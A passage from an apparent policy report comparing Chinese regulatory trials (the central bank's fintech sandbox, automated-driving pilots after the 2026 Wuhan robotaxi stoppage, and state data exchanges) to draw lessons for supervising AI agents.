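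The central bank, the People's Bank of China, launched its own regulatory sandbox in Beijing on December 5, 2019. *PBOC Launches Regulatory Sandbox Pilot to Foster Beijing's Fintech Innovation* (Tang, 2019) listed better service, greater efficiency and consumer protection among the program's aims. A central bank official said the program would standardize and guide innovation rather than just encourage it, according to Yicai Global's *Unlike UK's Regulatory Sandbox, China's Is Only for Licensed Firms, PBOC Says*.

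The condition in that title partly answers Sun's objection. Only institutions that already hold a financial licence may enter the Chinese sandbox, so a technology company cannot use it to get its first one, as the lawyer Victor Ho explains in Asian Legal Business' *First in Fintech*. Once a product leaves the sandbox, it comes under the same regulation as other financial products. Under these rules, the founder of a new lending website in 2013 would have had to get a licence or find a licensed partner before applying.

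The central bank chose the sandbox's first six projects in January 2020, according to Liao's *World's Biggest Bank Is Among First Firms to Try China's Fintech Sandbox* (2020). One was a system from the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China that used networked devices to trace goods for supply chain finance. In April the program expanded to Shanghai, Chongqing, Shenzhen, Hangzhou, Suzhou and the Xiong'an New Area, according to Caixin's *China Expands Fintech ‘Regulatory Sandbox’ to Shanghai, Shenzhen* (2020). Shanghai began with eight projects that July, according to Tang's *China’s Central Bank to Test New Fintech in Shanghai Sandbox* (2020). CoinGeek's *China adds 9th city to fintech regulatory sandbox* reports that Chengdu later became the ninth site.

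Several of these sites are among China's richest cities, which fits the positive selection that Wang and Yang found in other experiments. The sandbox also selects its companies and products. China Banking News counted nine national joint-stock banks and 12 city banks among the participants around the end of 2020. Most projects carried low risk, according to *金融强国视域下中国版"监管沙盒"的构建与完善* (2024), a Chinese assessment of the program. A clean record for low-risk products from established banks would be weak evidence of how a riskier product from a new company might behave.

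### A bank robot's path through the sandbox

The program was still taking new products in 2025, when China Construction Bank's Shanghai branch submitted a declaration, *金融科技创新应用声明书* (2025), for a humanoid robot that works in bank lobbies. The robot uses a large language model to answer questions, directs customers to the right counter or machine, and picks up paper queue tickets with a mechanical hand. The bank planned to start with two branches on December 1, 2025. The robot's listed tasks do not include moving money, which makes it much safer than a payment agent, but the declaration still covers every stage from the product's entry to its withdrawal.

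To enter the sandbox, the bank gave details of its licence and supplied two assessments, each valid for two years. Its own compliance and legal departments concluded on April 18, 2025 that the service was lawful, and its financial technology department concluded on May 8 that the robot met the relevant technical requirements. The technical assessment lists one mandatory national standard (on labeling AI-generated content), nine recommended industry standards and one central bank regulation. It states that the robot complies with them but gives no test result or error rate. The declaration names no outside assessor.

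Public disclosure gives outsiders some chance to check that judgment. The bank names five risks: data leaks, cyberattacks or interruptions, misunderstood questions, equipment faults, and "hallucinations," or plausible but false answers from the language model. To limit hallucinations, it plans to warn customers with signs and spoken notices, keep the model to financial topics, review its stored information regularly, and pass questions it cannot answer to human staff. Some of the text looks like a template. For example, the bank promises to protect each party's resources in a multi-party computing arrangement, though it also states that no third party is involved.

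The bank promises to cover in full any financial loss that is not the customer's own fault, and it mentions reserve funds and insurance. The annex that should explain the arrangement gives no amounts or deadlines, and most of it describes how staff will correct the language model. The commitment is still fairly strong compared with one in a declaration published by the People's Bank of China in Nanjing. There, the applicant promises to help customers obtain reasonable compensation through legal channels, which could leave a customer waiting for a court to rule.

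Customers can complain to the bank at a branch, by telephone or through its app. They can also go to the Payment and Clearing Association of China, an industry body that investigates complaints about sandbox products and resolves them by mediation. This second channel matters because a bank that handles every complaint itself can treat a pattern of errors as unrelated misunderstandings.

The bank promises stress tests and emergency drills before launch and automatic checks around the clock afterwards. An engineer should respond to a reported fault within five minutes. If remote help does not work, someone should reach the branch within two hours and fix the problem within another two. In an emergency, the bank can stop taking new business. The automatic checks cover system links, interfaces, software functions and hardware, so they should catch a robot that stops working, but they may miss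 one that is running normally and gives a customer the wrong fee.

The bank must withdraw the robot if it does not meet regulators' requirements or has a serious defect that nobody can fix. Staff would then notify customers, end their agreements, return any money due under them, shut the system down and clean up the data. The declaration gives much less detail about success and sets no safety result that the robot must achieve before the bank can introduce it in more branches.

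The 2024 assessment found that the sandbox had a complete procedure from entry to exit but had weaknesses in project selection, the protection of customers' rights and continuing supervision. It called for clearer entry standards and better supervision after products leave the sandbox. Supervision after exit is especially important for software based on a language model, because a company can update the model after the trial and change how the product behaves.

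### What researchers have measured

Tian, Li and Li (2024), in *试验性监管能抑制区域金融风险吗*, asked whether the sandbox reduced financial risk in the regions that hosted it. They treated its introduction as a natural experiment, using its uneven rollout to estimate its effect, with data on small and medium-sized banks from 2015 to 2022. They found that risk fell significantly, especially among rural commercial banks with fewer assets, higher initial risk and less valuable franchises. They attribute the improvement to more transparent banks, more efficient operations and a larger pool of skilled staff.

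This result is encouraging, but it concerns the soundness of banks. A bank can become less likely to fail while its customers receive more wrong answers or lose more money to fraud. The cause is also hard to isolate, because regulators were closing online lenders during the same years and several sandbox cities had been major centers of that industry. It is somewhat surprising that a program of mostly low-risk projects would make small rural banks safer, though pilot cities may have attracted extra supervision and talent.

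*金融科技会诱发企业超额银行借款吗？* (Chen, Zhen and colleagues, 2024) examined a different central bank program, which ran pilots to promote the use of financial technology. Using data from 2016 to 2021 on companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen, it found that the technology led companies to borrow more from banks than was optimal for them. Banks lent too much as they competed for customers, so companies with poor results could get excessive loans, and their risk of default rose. A study that measured only the volume of lending could have reported the same change as a benefit.

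*FinTech regulation and banks' risk-taking* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) examines how regulating financial technology affects the formal banking system. Smaller banks and those with larger capital buffers tended to benefit more. This supports the case for regulating new financial firms, since gaps in the rules for them can affect ordinary banks, but the study does not test the sandbox's entry or exit procedures.

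All three studies measured the condition of banks or companies, not harm to customers. The Payment and Clearing Association already takes complaints about sandbox products, so it could publish the number of complaints and confirmed losses per million uses. Regulators could then compare a sandbox product with similar products outside the sandbox, as long as customers of both knew where to complain.

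### The five questions applied to finance

The two cases differ most at entry and are closest in how little anyone published about harm while the products were in use.

| Question | Peer-to-peer lending | Central bank's sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Did organizers require safety measures for entry? | Not during the early boom; national requirements came in August 2016 | Yes: a licence, two assessments and plans for compensation, complaints and withdrawal |
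| Did anyone measure safety during the trial? | Public figures mainly tracked platforms and loans | Banks promise monitoring, but the robot's declaration sets no target for errors |
| Could a supervisor stop it? | Yes, but regulators used the power widely only after the industry had grown | Yes: a product that fails regulators' requirements must withdraw |
| Did anyone check safety at exit? | There was no trial to exit | A procedure exists, but the 2024 assessment found continuing supervision weak |
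| Did the requirements pass into binding national rules? | Yes, late, and the whole industry then closed | Partly: ordinary financial law applies after exit, but many of the technical standards are voluntary |

Safety was added to online lending later, whereas the sandbox is closer to embedding it, with a gap at the last step. Two of the standards in the robot's technical assessment, on the security of financial innovations and on monitoring their risks, date from 2020, just after the sandbox opened. The timing is consistent with the central bank having turned its early experience into standards, but does not prove it. Both standards carry the code JR/T, which marks a recommended standard for the finance industry. A bank has strong reasons to follow a standard that its supervisor recommends, while a software company with no financial licence can ignore one more easily.

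### Control over entry or the memory of a crisis

One explanation for the sandbox's safeguards is that national regulators controlled who could enter. A bank that wants to launch a robot already depends on its licence, so it has a lot to lose by refusing to promise compensation or a way to withdraw. The central bank, which ran the sandbox, shared this control with the banking regulator, which had issued China Construction Bank's licence. Both were national institutions, so a bank could not escape them by moving to another province.

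The safeguards may instead have come from the lending crisis. By the time the sandbox opened, more than three years after the 2016 rules, thousands of platforms had failed or closed and officials had seen how savers could be harmed. Sun's 2017 warning about insufficient regulation shows that this kind of concern existed inside the central bank before the sandbox began. The official who presented the program in 2019 also spoke of hidden risks in financial innovation.

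The dates of the rules that China Construction Bank cites help to separate the two explanations. The rule requiring financial institutions to verify customers' identities and keep transaction records dates from 2007, long before the lending crisis, and applied to banks because they were already regulated. The central bank's consumer protection measures and the two standards for financial innovation date from 2020, after most lending platforms were gone. Control over licensed firms is therefore enough to explain some of the safeguards, but the crisis may have contributed to the newer ones.

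The crisis also does not explain why regulators closed the lending platforms but gave the banks a supervised trial, since they had the same recent losses in mind in both cases. Licensing explains the difference, because regulators already knew the banks, had staff who inspected them, and could punish them without shutting down an entire industry.

Britain's sandbox offers a limited comparison. Its regulator also restricted risk to consumers, although Britain had not had a peer-to-peer lending collapse on China's scale. But Britain had been through the global financial crisis a few years earlier, so its officials also had a recent disaster to remember. A better test would be a field in which a national regulator controlled entry before any serious harm had occurred.

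Control over entry is the better explanation for how safety requirements got into the sandbox, though the crisis probably made officials more willing to insist on them. This judgment is tentative because it rests on only two cases from one sector. If the same holds for AI agents, a bank's payment agent could face entry conditions from the start, because the bank already answers to financial regulators. A general-purpose agent that pays bills through a user's existing accounts might reach the same customers without its developer asking a financial regulator for permission.

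## The record in automated driving: from test roads to mandatory standards

A car needs a number plate from the police to use a public road in China, so officials controlled automated cars from the first tests. Cities began admitting them to public roads in about 2018, under rules on safety drivers, insurance and crash reports. In July 2026 the government issued its first mandatory national standard for self-driving cars, which takes effect on July 1, 2027. Meanwhile, carmakers sold simpler driver-assistance features nationwide without such trials. Comparing the two helps test the tentative finding from finance that trials include safety requirements when a national regulator controls who may enter.

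### Who is driving at each level

China classifies driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5 in a recommended national standard from 2021, which broadly follows an international scale. Most of the dispute is about Levels 2 to 5.

- Level 2: the system steers and brakes, but the driver must watch the road the whole time. Chinese regulators call this combined driver assistance.
- Level 3: the car drives itself under set conditions, such as slow motorway traffic, and a person must take over when the system asks.
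- Level 4: the car needs no human help within its set conditions and must bring itself to a safe state if something fails. Robotaxis, or taxis without a driver, belong here.
- Level 5: the car can drive itself anywhere a person could.

At Level 3 and above, the system performs the entire driving task, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an online guide that its author compiled with language models and checked with experts in China. At Level 2, the driver remains responsible, even if the car does nearly all the steering.

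An agent that waits for the user to approve each payment resembles a Level 2 car, and one that pays bills overnight is closer to Level 4. Supervision tends to lapse with both agents and cars, because people stop paying attention to a system that rarely makes mistakes.

### From 5.6 kilometers of road to production cars

On March 1, 2018, Shanghai issued China's first number plates for road tests of connected vehicles, valid on one 5.6-kilometer stretch. It published its test rules the same day, becoming the second city, after Beijing, to do so, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Timeline of city's development of robotaxi industry* (2025). That April, MIIT and the ministries of public security and transport issued national rules. A test driver had to stay in the driver's seat, ready to take over, and each vehicle needed at least 5 million yuan (about $700,000) of accident insurance.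 Companies had to record data from before any crash and report serious crashes within 24 hours. Officials could cancel a company's permission to test.

The same ministries replaced these rules with a broader version that took effect on September 1, 2021. It covers both road testing and "demonstration application," in which test cars carry people or goods. Cities still build on it. The draft *厦门市智能网联汽车道路测试、示范应用、示范运营实施细则* (2026), from the industry bureau in the southeastern city of Xiamen, cites the 2021 rules and adds a third stage, "demonstration operation," for services run as a business.

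A company must meet testing requirements at each stage before moving to the next. In Pingshan, a district of Shenzhen, a type of vehicle generally needs 15,000 kilometers of local road tests before it can be tested with the driver's seat empty. It then needs 8,000 kilometers of driverless tests before it can carry passengers or goods in a demonstration. Each vehicle must complete another 240 hours or 1,000 kilometers of driverless demonstration before the company can charge for rides. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* describes many such local rules, and those that cities issued or revised in 2026 are quite specific.

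| Duty | An example from the local rules of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Safety officer | Jiangmen: at least one remote officer for every three vehicles, with 40 hours of training and 50 hours of remote-control practice |
| Insurance | Pingshan: at least 10 million yuan per vehicle for motorway tests |
| Data recording | Xinjiang: at least 90 seconds before a crash or system failure, kept for at least a year |
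| Remote takeover | Pingshan: staff must be able to monitor a driverless car and intervene or arrange human control |
| Stranded vehicles | Shanghai: staff must set out for a car that cannot continue within 15 minutes of the failure |
| Accident reporting | Pingshan: a first report within 12 hours, or one hour after certain serious outcomes |
| Suspension | Shanghai: the company must stop at once after a crash that injures someone or sets off an airbag |

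Many of these details are recent, so they cannot show how strict the early trials were. But the first national rules already provided for a human supervisor, insurance, recording, reporting and a power to stop.

Shenzhen went beyond test permits with a regulation on connected vehicles, adopted on June 23, 2022 and in force from August 1. It was China's first local law in the field and covered testing, registration, data security and liability. National traffic law assumed a human driver, but Shenzhen made the owner or manager of a driverless car responsible for its crashes and allowed them to seek compensation from the manufacturer if a defect was to blame. Since March 2026, manufacturers or sellers have also had to connect a Level 3 or 4 car to a government monitoring platform before registering it, and to file software updates that affect automated driving.

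On November 17, 2023, four ministries launched a pilot for production cars with Level 3 or 4 functions. Carmakers, together with a company that would operate the vehicles, could seek approval for a model and then run it on designated roads. The notice covered safety monitoring, accident handling, and suspension and withdrawal from the pilot. The ministries chose nine groups of companies in June 2024, and MIIT approved the first two Level 3 models on December 15, 2025. Changan's Deepal SL03 could drive itself in motorway traffic jams in Chongqing at up to 50 kilometers per hour, and the Arcfox Alpha S could drive itself on certain Beijing roads at up to 80. The first approvals came two years after the notice, which suggests that approval was not a formality.

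### What the test mileage can show

MIIT has reported more than 20,000 test licences, 57,000 kilometers of open roads and 220 million kilometers of testing. AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China issues more than 20,000 intelligent connected vehicle test licenses* presents these as 2026 figures, but they look more like running totals since testing began. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai strengthens intelligent connected vehicle development* (2026) reports that 932 licensed vehicles from 41 companies had covered 34.55 million kilometers in about 1.88 million hours of testing. Their average speed was about 18 kilometers per hour, so much of the testing was probably slow city driving. Of these vehicles, 192 had completed about 556,000 passenger orders.

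These headline figures measure how much the cars drove, but not how often they crashed or needed a safety driver to step in.

Even if nobody had died in the 220 million kilometers, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.4 deaths per 100 million kilometers, by the rule used earlier for trials without incidents. The rate on American roads is about 0.8. It would take roughly 375 million kilometers without a death to show that the cars were at least that safe, and even this calculation treats many companies' cars and software versions as if they were one. Human supervisors were also present for much of the distance and presumably prevented some crashes.

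The thresholds for individual vehicles are far lower. A car that completes 1,000 kilometers without a crash could still average one crash every 333 kilometers. Regulators can learn more quickly from minor crashes and human interventions because these happen more often. Tianjin proposed this approach in a September 2026 draft, which would assess companies on their crash rates, critical intervention rates and emergency response before they could start a commercial pilot.

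Local officials already receive much of the necessary information. In Shanghai, companies must report every June and December if they are testing on the road, and quarterly if they are running demonstrations. Passengers would benefit if the city published each company's crash and intervention rates from these reports. Outsiders now depend heavily on news coverage, which misses incidents that journalists don't hear about. For example, the AI Incident Database's *Entity: Baidu* collects press reports about the company's robotaxis, including one of an alleged collision with a pedestrian.

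The choice of roads also affects the results. In explaining its 2026 rules, Xinjiang tells officials to avoid expressways, long tunnels, sharp bends, steep slopes and heavily populated areas. This protects the public during early tests, but it is also positive selection, because the cars are tested on easier roads. Mountainous Chongqing requires manufacturers to assess their cars on steep gradients, sharp curves, bridges and tunnels, and in rain or fog. A clean record there would be more useful to other cities than one from Xinjiang's easier roads.

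Official targets give companies and districts more reason to expand than to look for faults. Shanghai's *"模速智行"行动计划* (2026), an action plan from three city departments, sets 2027 goals of more than 6 million passengers, 800,000 containers of cargo and 5,000 kilometers of open roads.

### The Wuhan stoppage

Wuhan, a city of more than 13 million people in central China, became one of the main markets for Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the internet company Baidu, which had more than 1,000 robotaxis there by late 2024. At 8:57 p.m. on March 31, 2026, police began receiving reports that Apollo Go cars were blocking roads, according to Caixin's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic officer said in a video that at least 100 vehicles had stopped, Reuters reported the next day.

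Some cars stopped on elevated roads, and passengers waited up to two hours, according to Gioino (2026) in Fortune China. One passenger said the emergency button repeatedly cut off his calls and that he had to ring customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered. Police reported no injuries. Ifeng's *萝卜快跑武汉"趴窝"百日* (2026) describes several rear-end collisions, and Caixin's summary mentions minor ones.

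Police attributed the stoppage to a system failure. Ifeng claims, without naming a source, that the cars lost their connection to Baidu's cloud system, which triggered a "minimal-risk" response that made them stop where they were. In late July, nearly four months later, neither the government nor Baidu had published details of the cause, according to a Bloomberg report carried by The Star as *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026).

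If Ifeng's account is right, each car may have done roughly what its designers intended. Stopping is reasonable when one car loses its connection on a quiet street, but dangerous when a hundred cars stop at once, some of them on elevated roads. Test mileage would probably not have predicted this, because the calculation above assumes that failures occur independently. If cars share a server, its failure can affect all of them at once, even after a year of safe driving.

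Remote supervisors have the same weakness. With one officer for every three vehicles, a hundred stopped cars would occupy 34 officers at once, and none of them could steer a car if the connection had failed. Companies that run AI agents from a central system could face a similar problem, because a faulty update could make thousands of agents repeat the same wrong payment within minutes, even if each had passed its own test.

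The authorities acted quickly. By April 1, Apollo Go had suspended service throughout Wuhan. On April 14, MIIT and the ministries of public security and transport held a meeting and ordered local governments to inspect their own programs and correct problems, according to Xinhua's *China urges orderly road testing of intelligent connected vehicles* (2026). Wang and Woo, reporting for Reuters, linked the order to the Wuhan outage.

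Regulators also stopped issuing new Level 4 licences, which prevented companies from adding robotaxis, starting new tests or entering new cities. Services already running elsewhere continued. The ministries did not announce a freeze, and these details come from unnamed people quoted by Bloomberg in The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). The same report describes an earlier freeze, which began in late 2024 and lasted several months, after Wuhan residents protested that robotaxis would take taxi drivers' jobs. Regulators have therefore frozen licences over public discontent as well as safety.

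The freeze did not halt growth entirely. By late May, two of Baidu's rivals, Pony.ai and WeRide, had added hundreds of driverless cars that year, according to Caixin's *China Robotaxi Firms Expand Fleets Despite Regulatory Pause* (2026). They may have added many of these cars before April or under licences they already held. On May 25, while the safety review was still under way, Shenzhen amended its regulation to open more of the city to robotaxis and lower the barriers to entry.

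The national review ended in late June, and some cities gradually began issuing permits again. One of the first went to the driving-software company Momenta for trials in Shenzhen. Apollo Go had returned to three Wuhan districts by August 3, after about four months, according to Ifeng's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026).

This intervention was fast and effective compared with the response to online lending. The end of the freeze is less reassuring, because no public finding explains what Baidu fixed or what standard it had to meet before returning. Other robotaxi companies may have learned the cause through official channels, but engineers in other industries whose systems depend on a central server cannot learn from it.

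### Driver assistance without a pilot

The fatal crash that most alarmed the Chinese public in these years involved a privately owned car with Level 2 driver assistance. On March 29, 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier on a motorway in the eastern province of Anhui, and three university students died. According to Xiaomi, the car was traveling at 116 kilometers per hour with the assistance system on as it approached a lane closed for roadworks. The system warned of an obstacle, the driver took control, and the car struck the barrier a few seconds later at about 97 kilometers per hour.

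The case shows that a driver's formal responsibility may mean little in practice. She was supposed to watch the road throughout, but the system did most of the driving, and she had only a few seconds to correct it. A user who gets a warning just as an agent is sending money would have a similar problem.

On April 16, 2025, MIIT called in carmakers and told them to test driver-assistance functions thoroughly, avoid exaggerated advertising and keep tighter control of software updates sent to cars already on the road. That September it published a draft mandatory standard for driver assistance as a whole. The final version, GB 47955-2026, was approved on June 27, 2026 and takes effect on January 1, 2027.

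The standard covers basic single-lane systems, multi-lane systems and systems that follow a navigation route. It sets requirements for their functions, data recording, safety guarantees and user training, according to AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026). Huawei, Xiaomi, BYD and Tesla helped draft it (Internet Info Agency, 2026). These companies know the technology well, but they have a commercial interest in rules that their existing cars can meet.

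MIIT had organized work on the standard since 2024, before the March 2025 crash, according to China Electronics News's *《智能网联汽车 组合驾驶辅助系统安全要求》强制性国标发布* (2026). The crash may have hurried the drafters or made them stricter, but measuring its influence would require comparing drafts from before and after it.

Combined driver assistance was already common by the time the standard was approved. China Electronics News reports that 70 percent of new passenger cars sold in 2026 had it, and more than 30 percent had the navigation-guided kind. The earlier national standards for single-lane and multi-lane systems were only recommended. Consumers could therefore buy a car that changed lanes by itself on any motorway in the country, while robotaxi companies with trained staff had to apply for permission to use particular streets.

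One reason for the difference is that a driverless robotaxi has nobody on board to correct its mistakes, whereas Level 2 keeps a licensed driver behind the wheel. Driver assistance may also prevent crashes caused by inattentive drivers, so delaying its sale for a long trial could have led to more deaths. But regulators could have asked for crash data from the start without delaying sales. In August 2026, MIIT and three other government bodies began a year-long campaign to check whether carmakers have properly tested these functions, described them honestly and kept the logs that investigators need.

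### Where the mandatory clauses came from

The standard for Levels 3 and 4, GB 44721-2026, replaces a recommended standard from 2024. It requires an automated system to be at least as safe as a qualified and attentive driver. Manufacturers must manage safety throughout the product's life and run simulation, field and road tests. A Level 3 car must check whether its driver is ready to take over, according to Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026). Inspectors review the company's safety file and confirm its claims with tests.

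The clearest documented influence on the mandatory standard is an international rule. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, MIIT states that the Chinese standard fully covers the core technical requirements of the United Nations' Global Technical Regulation No. 26 on automated driving and adds national ones. China helped develop that regulation, so its pilots may have influenced the mandatory standard indirectly, through what Chinese engineers brought to the international negotiations. However, MIIT does not trace particular clauses to a pilot city in its statement.

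Data recording is the requirement most likely to have moved from pilots into binding rules. The first test rules required it in 2018, and Shenzhen issued a local technical standard for automated-driving recorders on August 22, 2023. The mandatory national standard, GB 44497-2024, followed about a year later and took effect on January 1, 2026. This sequence is consistent with national drafters learning from the pilots, but regulators abroad were also developing rules for such recorders, so the drafters could have drawn on several models.

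One reported clause closely matches the Wuhan failure. According to Ifeng, the version that drafters completed on June 16, 2026 requires a car to handle the situation with its own systems when communication is unstable or remote help fails. TechNode's *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public* (2026) confirms that the final text covers remote assistance. The ministry's consultation on the draft closed on April 13, two weeks after the stoppage, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology closes consultation on safety requirements*. A similar consultation that autumn ran for two months, so the draft was almost certainly public before the cars stopped. The drafters may have added the clause because of Wuhan, or they may have foreseen the problem.

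The national legislature gave a proposed revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law its first reading on August 25, 2026. OECD's *Autonomous Vehicle Malfunction in Wuhan Prompts Chinese Road Safety Law Reform* (2026), a machine-written entry in an incident monitor, attributes the revision to the Wuhan stoppage. But the public security ministry had already published a proposal to revise the law in 2021, so the stoppage did not start the process, though it may have sped it up or affected the revision's details.

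The draft law would require insurance for automated cars and allow regulators to suspend dangerous systems or order recalls. Unlike some local rules, it would also make the manufacturer or importer accept the penalty when a car breaks a traffic rule while driving itself, unless the company can prove that the automated function was not involved. In the eastern city of Jiaxing, whose regulation took effect in May 2026, the authorities pursue the vehicle's owner or manager. If passed, the national law would shift responsibility to the company best placed to fix the software.

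Central policy also influences regional rules. A month after the legislature published the draft, Xinjiang issued rules that, according to the region's own explanation, put a similar burden of proof on manufacturers after a crash. This resembles the copying of central policy that Luo and colleagues measured, and in this case copying would spread a fairly strict rule.

Incident reporting may become national too. On September 30, 2026, standards officials assigned a project to draft a mandatory standard for sending safety-event data from cars to company platforms and a national supervision platform. The standard would cover both driver assistance and automated driving. The project has an 18-month schedule, so a final text is unlikely before 2028. Regulators could use the data to compare crashes at different levels of automation, but the public would benefit only if regulators published the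 results.

### The five questions applied to driving

The supervised trials did much better than driver assistance at entry, and both lack public evidence on results.

| Question | Supervised robotaxi and Level 3 pilots | Driver assistance sold nationwide |
|---|---|---|
| Did organizers require safety measures for entry? | Yes: tests, insurance, recording and human supervision | Cars needed ordinary approval, but the standards for these functions were voluntary |
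| Did anyone measure safety during the trial? | Yes, through reports to officials, but headline figures mainly cover mileage and orders | There was no trial |
| Could a supervisor stop it? | Yes: regulators froze new licences in 2026 | Yes, through recalls and product approval, but only after sale had spread |
| Did anyone check safety at exit? | Partly: companies must meet thresholds to advance, but the 2026 review has no public findings | There was no exit |
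| Did the requirements pass into binding national rules? | Largely: data recording in January 2026 and system safety from July 2027 | Yes, late: from January 2027 |

Automated driving is therefore a fairly strong case of embedding, whereas in driver assistance safety was added later. The embedding is incomplete because the mandatory standard governs the vehicle more than the service around it. Local rules still determine the number of remote officers and the deadline for reaching stranded passengers, and Wuhan's passengers suffered from a poor emergency service as well as from stopped cars.

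This record supports the idea that control over entry can be enough to produce safety rules without a domestic disaster. Shanghai published its test rules more than two weeks before an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018, the first such death anywhere. Chinese officials required insurance and safety drivers because they could foresee what a car might do. Driving may be an unusually favorable case, because physical danger is easier to imagine than a slow leak of data.

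Driver assistance complicates this explanation. MIIT also had to approve each of these car models before it could be sold, yet it left the rules for driver-assistance functions voluntary while a human remained formally in charge. Control over market entry seems to lead to safety requirements only when officials treat the product as a new source of risk. An AI agent that asks its user to click "approve" could likewise be treated as ordinary software, leaving the user responsible for errors she has little chance of catching.

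## The record in data exchanges: safety rules that most trade may bypass

Companies need official permission to test driverless cars on Chinese streets, but they can usually sell each other data without using an official data exchange. A data exchange is a marketplace, usually owned by a local government, where organizations buy and sell data and related services. The leading exchanges check where the data came from and who is buying it, but according to official figures, only about a fifth of China's data trade went through the exchanges or was registered with them in 2024.

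### What the exchanges sell and why officials wanted them

One product on the Shenzhen exchange comes from the city's electricity supplier. It analyzes how much power a business uses and whether it pays its bills, which helps banks decide whether to lend to it. Bank of Ningbo approved a loan to an electronics manufacturer based on this analysis, according to *Better Governance to Unleash the Value of Data* (He and Arcesati, 2023). Other products include live parking information and material for training AI models. A buyer may receive a file, a report or a connection that lets its software send queries.

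Officials created the exchanges for two main reasons. In April 2020 the central leadership listed data as a factor of production alongside land, labor, capital and technology, and it wanted companies and government departments to share data they had kept to themselves. It also faced a large illegal trade in data. Researchers at Peking University estimated that the black market would reach 150 billion yuan in 2021, nearly twice a state-backed center's estimate of 81.5 billion for the legal market. Arcesati's *China activates data in the national interest* describes the state-backed marketplaces as meant to bring more legal certainty to this chaotic trade.

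### Two waves of exchanges

The first data exchange opened in 2015 in Guiyang, capital of the southwestern province of Guizhou, and dozens more followed. The Guiyang exchange aimed to handle 20 billion yuan of trade a year, but in 2020 it handled less than 5 million. From its opening to November 2022, it handled 121 deals worth about 201 million yuan, according to China Daily (2022). He and Arcesati describe the exchanges of this period as "empty shells." Buyers and sellers could not agree on what data was worth or who owned it, and China did not yet have its main laws on data security and personal information.

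A second wave began when Beijing opened its exchange, in March 2021 according to Liu and Wan. Shanghai followed later that year and Shenzhen in 2022. Local governments own or control the new exchanges, and the Guiyang exchange passed from private control to full state ownership. Besides introducing buyers to sellers, the newer exchanges arrange legal reviews, register products and supervise transactions.

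In January 2025, 39 exchanges, 14 more than a year earlier, listed a total of 38,925 products, according to CTILS's *A Preliminary Discussion on International Rules for Data Trade* (2025). *The Platform Paradigm for Data Value Realization* (Zhang and Tian, 2026) counts more than 50 institutions that local governments had set up or approved by the end of 2025, though some had stopped operating or existed only in name.

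The central government has tried to limit this growth. In December 2022 it issued its main policy on data as an economic resource, titled in English *Opinions of the CCP Central Committee and the State Council* (2022). Under the policy, officials must "strictly control the number of trading venues," but there is no set maximum, and local governments continued to open them.

### How much trade takes place elsewhere

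The National Data Administration, the government body responsible for developing the data economy, expected China's data trade to exceed 160 billion yuan in 2024. More than 30 billion yuan of this, or about 19 percent, was traded on the exchanges. *The People's Republic of Data* (2026), a brief from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, puts the exchanges' share in 2021 at under 5 percent. He and Arcesati cite an official figure of 2 percent for that year.

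Even 19 percent probably overstates the exchanges' role, because the total includes registered transactions, which companies may have arranged privately before recording them with an exchange. Some of the trade may also be fake. Fu and Zheng (2025) found in *Why Have “On-Exchange” Data Trading Institutions Performed Poorly?* that some exchanges with little real business padded their figures to look active.

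The available transaction totals differ widely. Zhang and Tian, who work at the State Information Center, a government research institute, give much lower figures than Xinhua's *China's first big data exchange registers 5.4b yuan in transactions* (2024) and the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing International Data Exchange Records Nearly CNY 10 Billion in Registered Transactions* (2025).

| | Official or state media figure | Zhang and Tian's total to the end of 2025 |
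|---|---|---|
| Guiyang | More than 5.4 billion yuan by August 2024 | Less than 2 billion yuan |
| Beijing | Nearly 10 billion yuan by the end of 2024 | About 1.5 billion yuan |
| All exchanges | More than 30 billion yuan in 2024 alone | About 10 to 20 billion yuan |

Zhang and Tian say only that they compiled their table from "relevant materials," so their figures are not clearly better than the official ones. The table may have left out registered deals. But if its figures are right, the exchanges' share was much smaller than a fifth. Even if the whole 20 billion yuan had changed hands in 2024, it would have been only an eighth of that year's trade.

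Trade in companies' data products and services rose by 39.8 percent in 2025, according to a national survey reported by Qiu (2026). The exchanges would have needed to grow about as fast to keep their share of the market.

### What happens when a company lists its data

A seller must first explain where its data came from. When the technology company Weiyan listed products in Shenzhen, a law firm checked whether they were lawful and secure, and a local standards institute checked their quality and whether intellectual property rights were protected. The exchange then reviewed their reports and the company's qualifications. If a product includes what Chinese law calls "important data," the Shanghai exchange's guidelines also require a security assessment and a regulator's consent before the transfer.

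Exchanges also review the buyer and try to control how it uses the data. Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and Guiyang have experimented with technology that makes data "usable but not visible." A bank might send a query about a borrower and receive a credit score, while the electricity records used to calculate it stay on the supplier's computers. Keeping the records there is similar to isolating an AI agent so that it can complete a task without copying everything it reads. The exchange can also log where the data came from, who received it and what they did with it.

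Personal data is the hardest case because a seller needs each person's informed consent. Most exchanges avoid it. But in 2023, Guiyang allowed a recruitment company to sell information from job seekers' résumés after hiding their identities. A law firm gave an opinion on the sale, and the job seekers received a share of the revenue.

These checks are weaker in practice than the written rules suggest. Exchanges and other bodies issue certificates recording who may hold, process or sell a dataset. Zhang and Tian found that most reviewers check whether the application is complete and correctly formatted, since tracing every record back to a lawful source would cost too much. A certificate could therefore cover data that someone collected illegally several steps earlier. If the buyer receives the actual file, the seller also has little chance of finding out whether the buyer copies or resells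 it.

Trusted data spaces, which Chinese officials are also promoting, are meant to deal with this last problem. Their members use one another's data on a shared platform, under common rules and technical controls. The idea is still at an early stage internationally. CTILS reports that 20 of the 185 data spaces identified worldwide by December 2024 were in operation. A data space also protects only the data that its members put into it, so a company can avoid its controls by emailing records to a customer instead.

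### Local rules and national law

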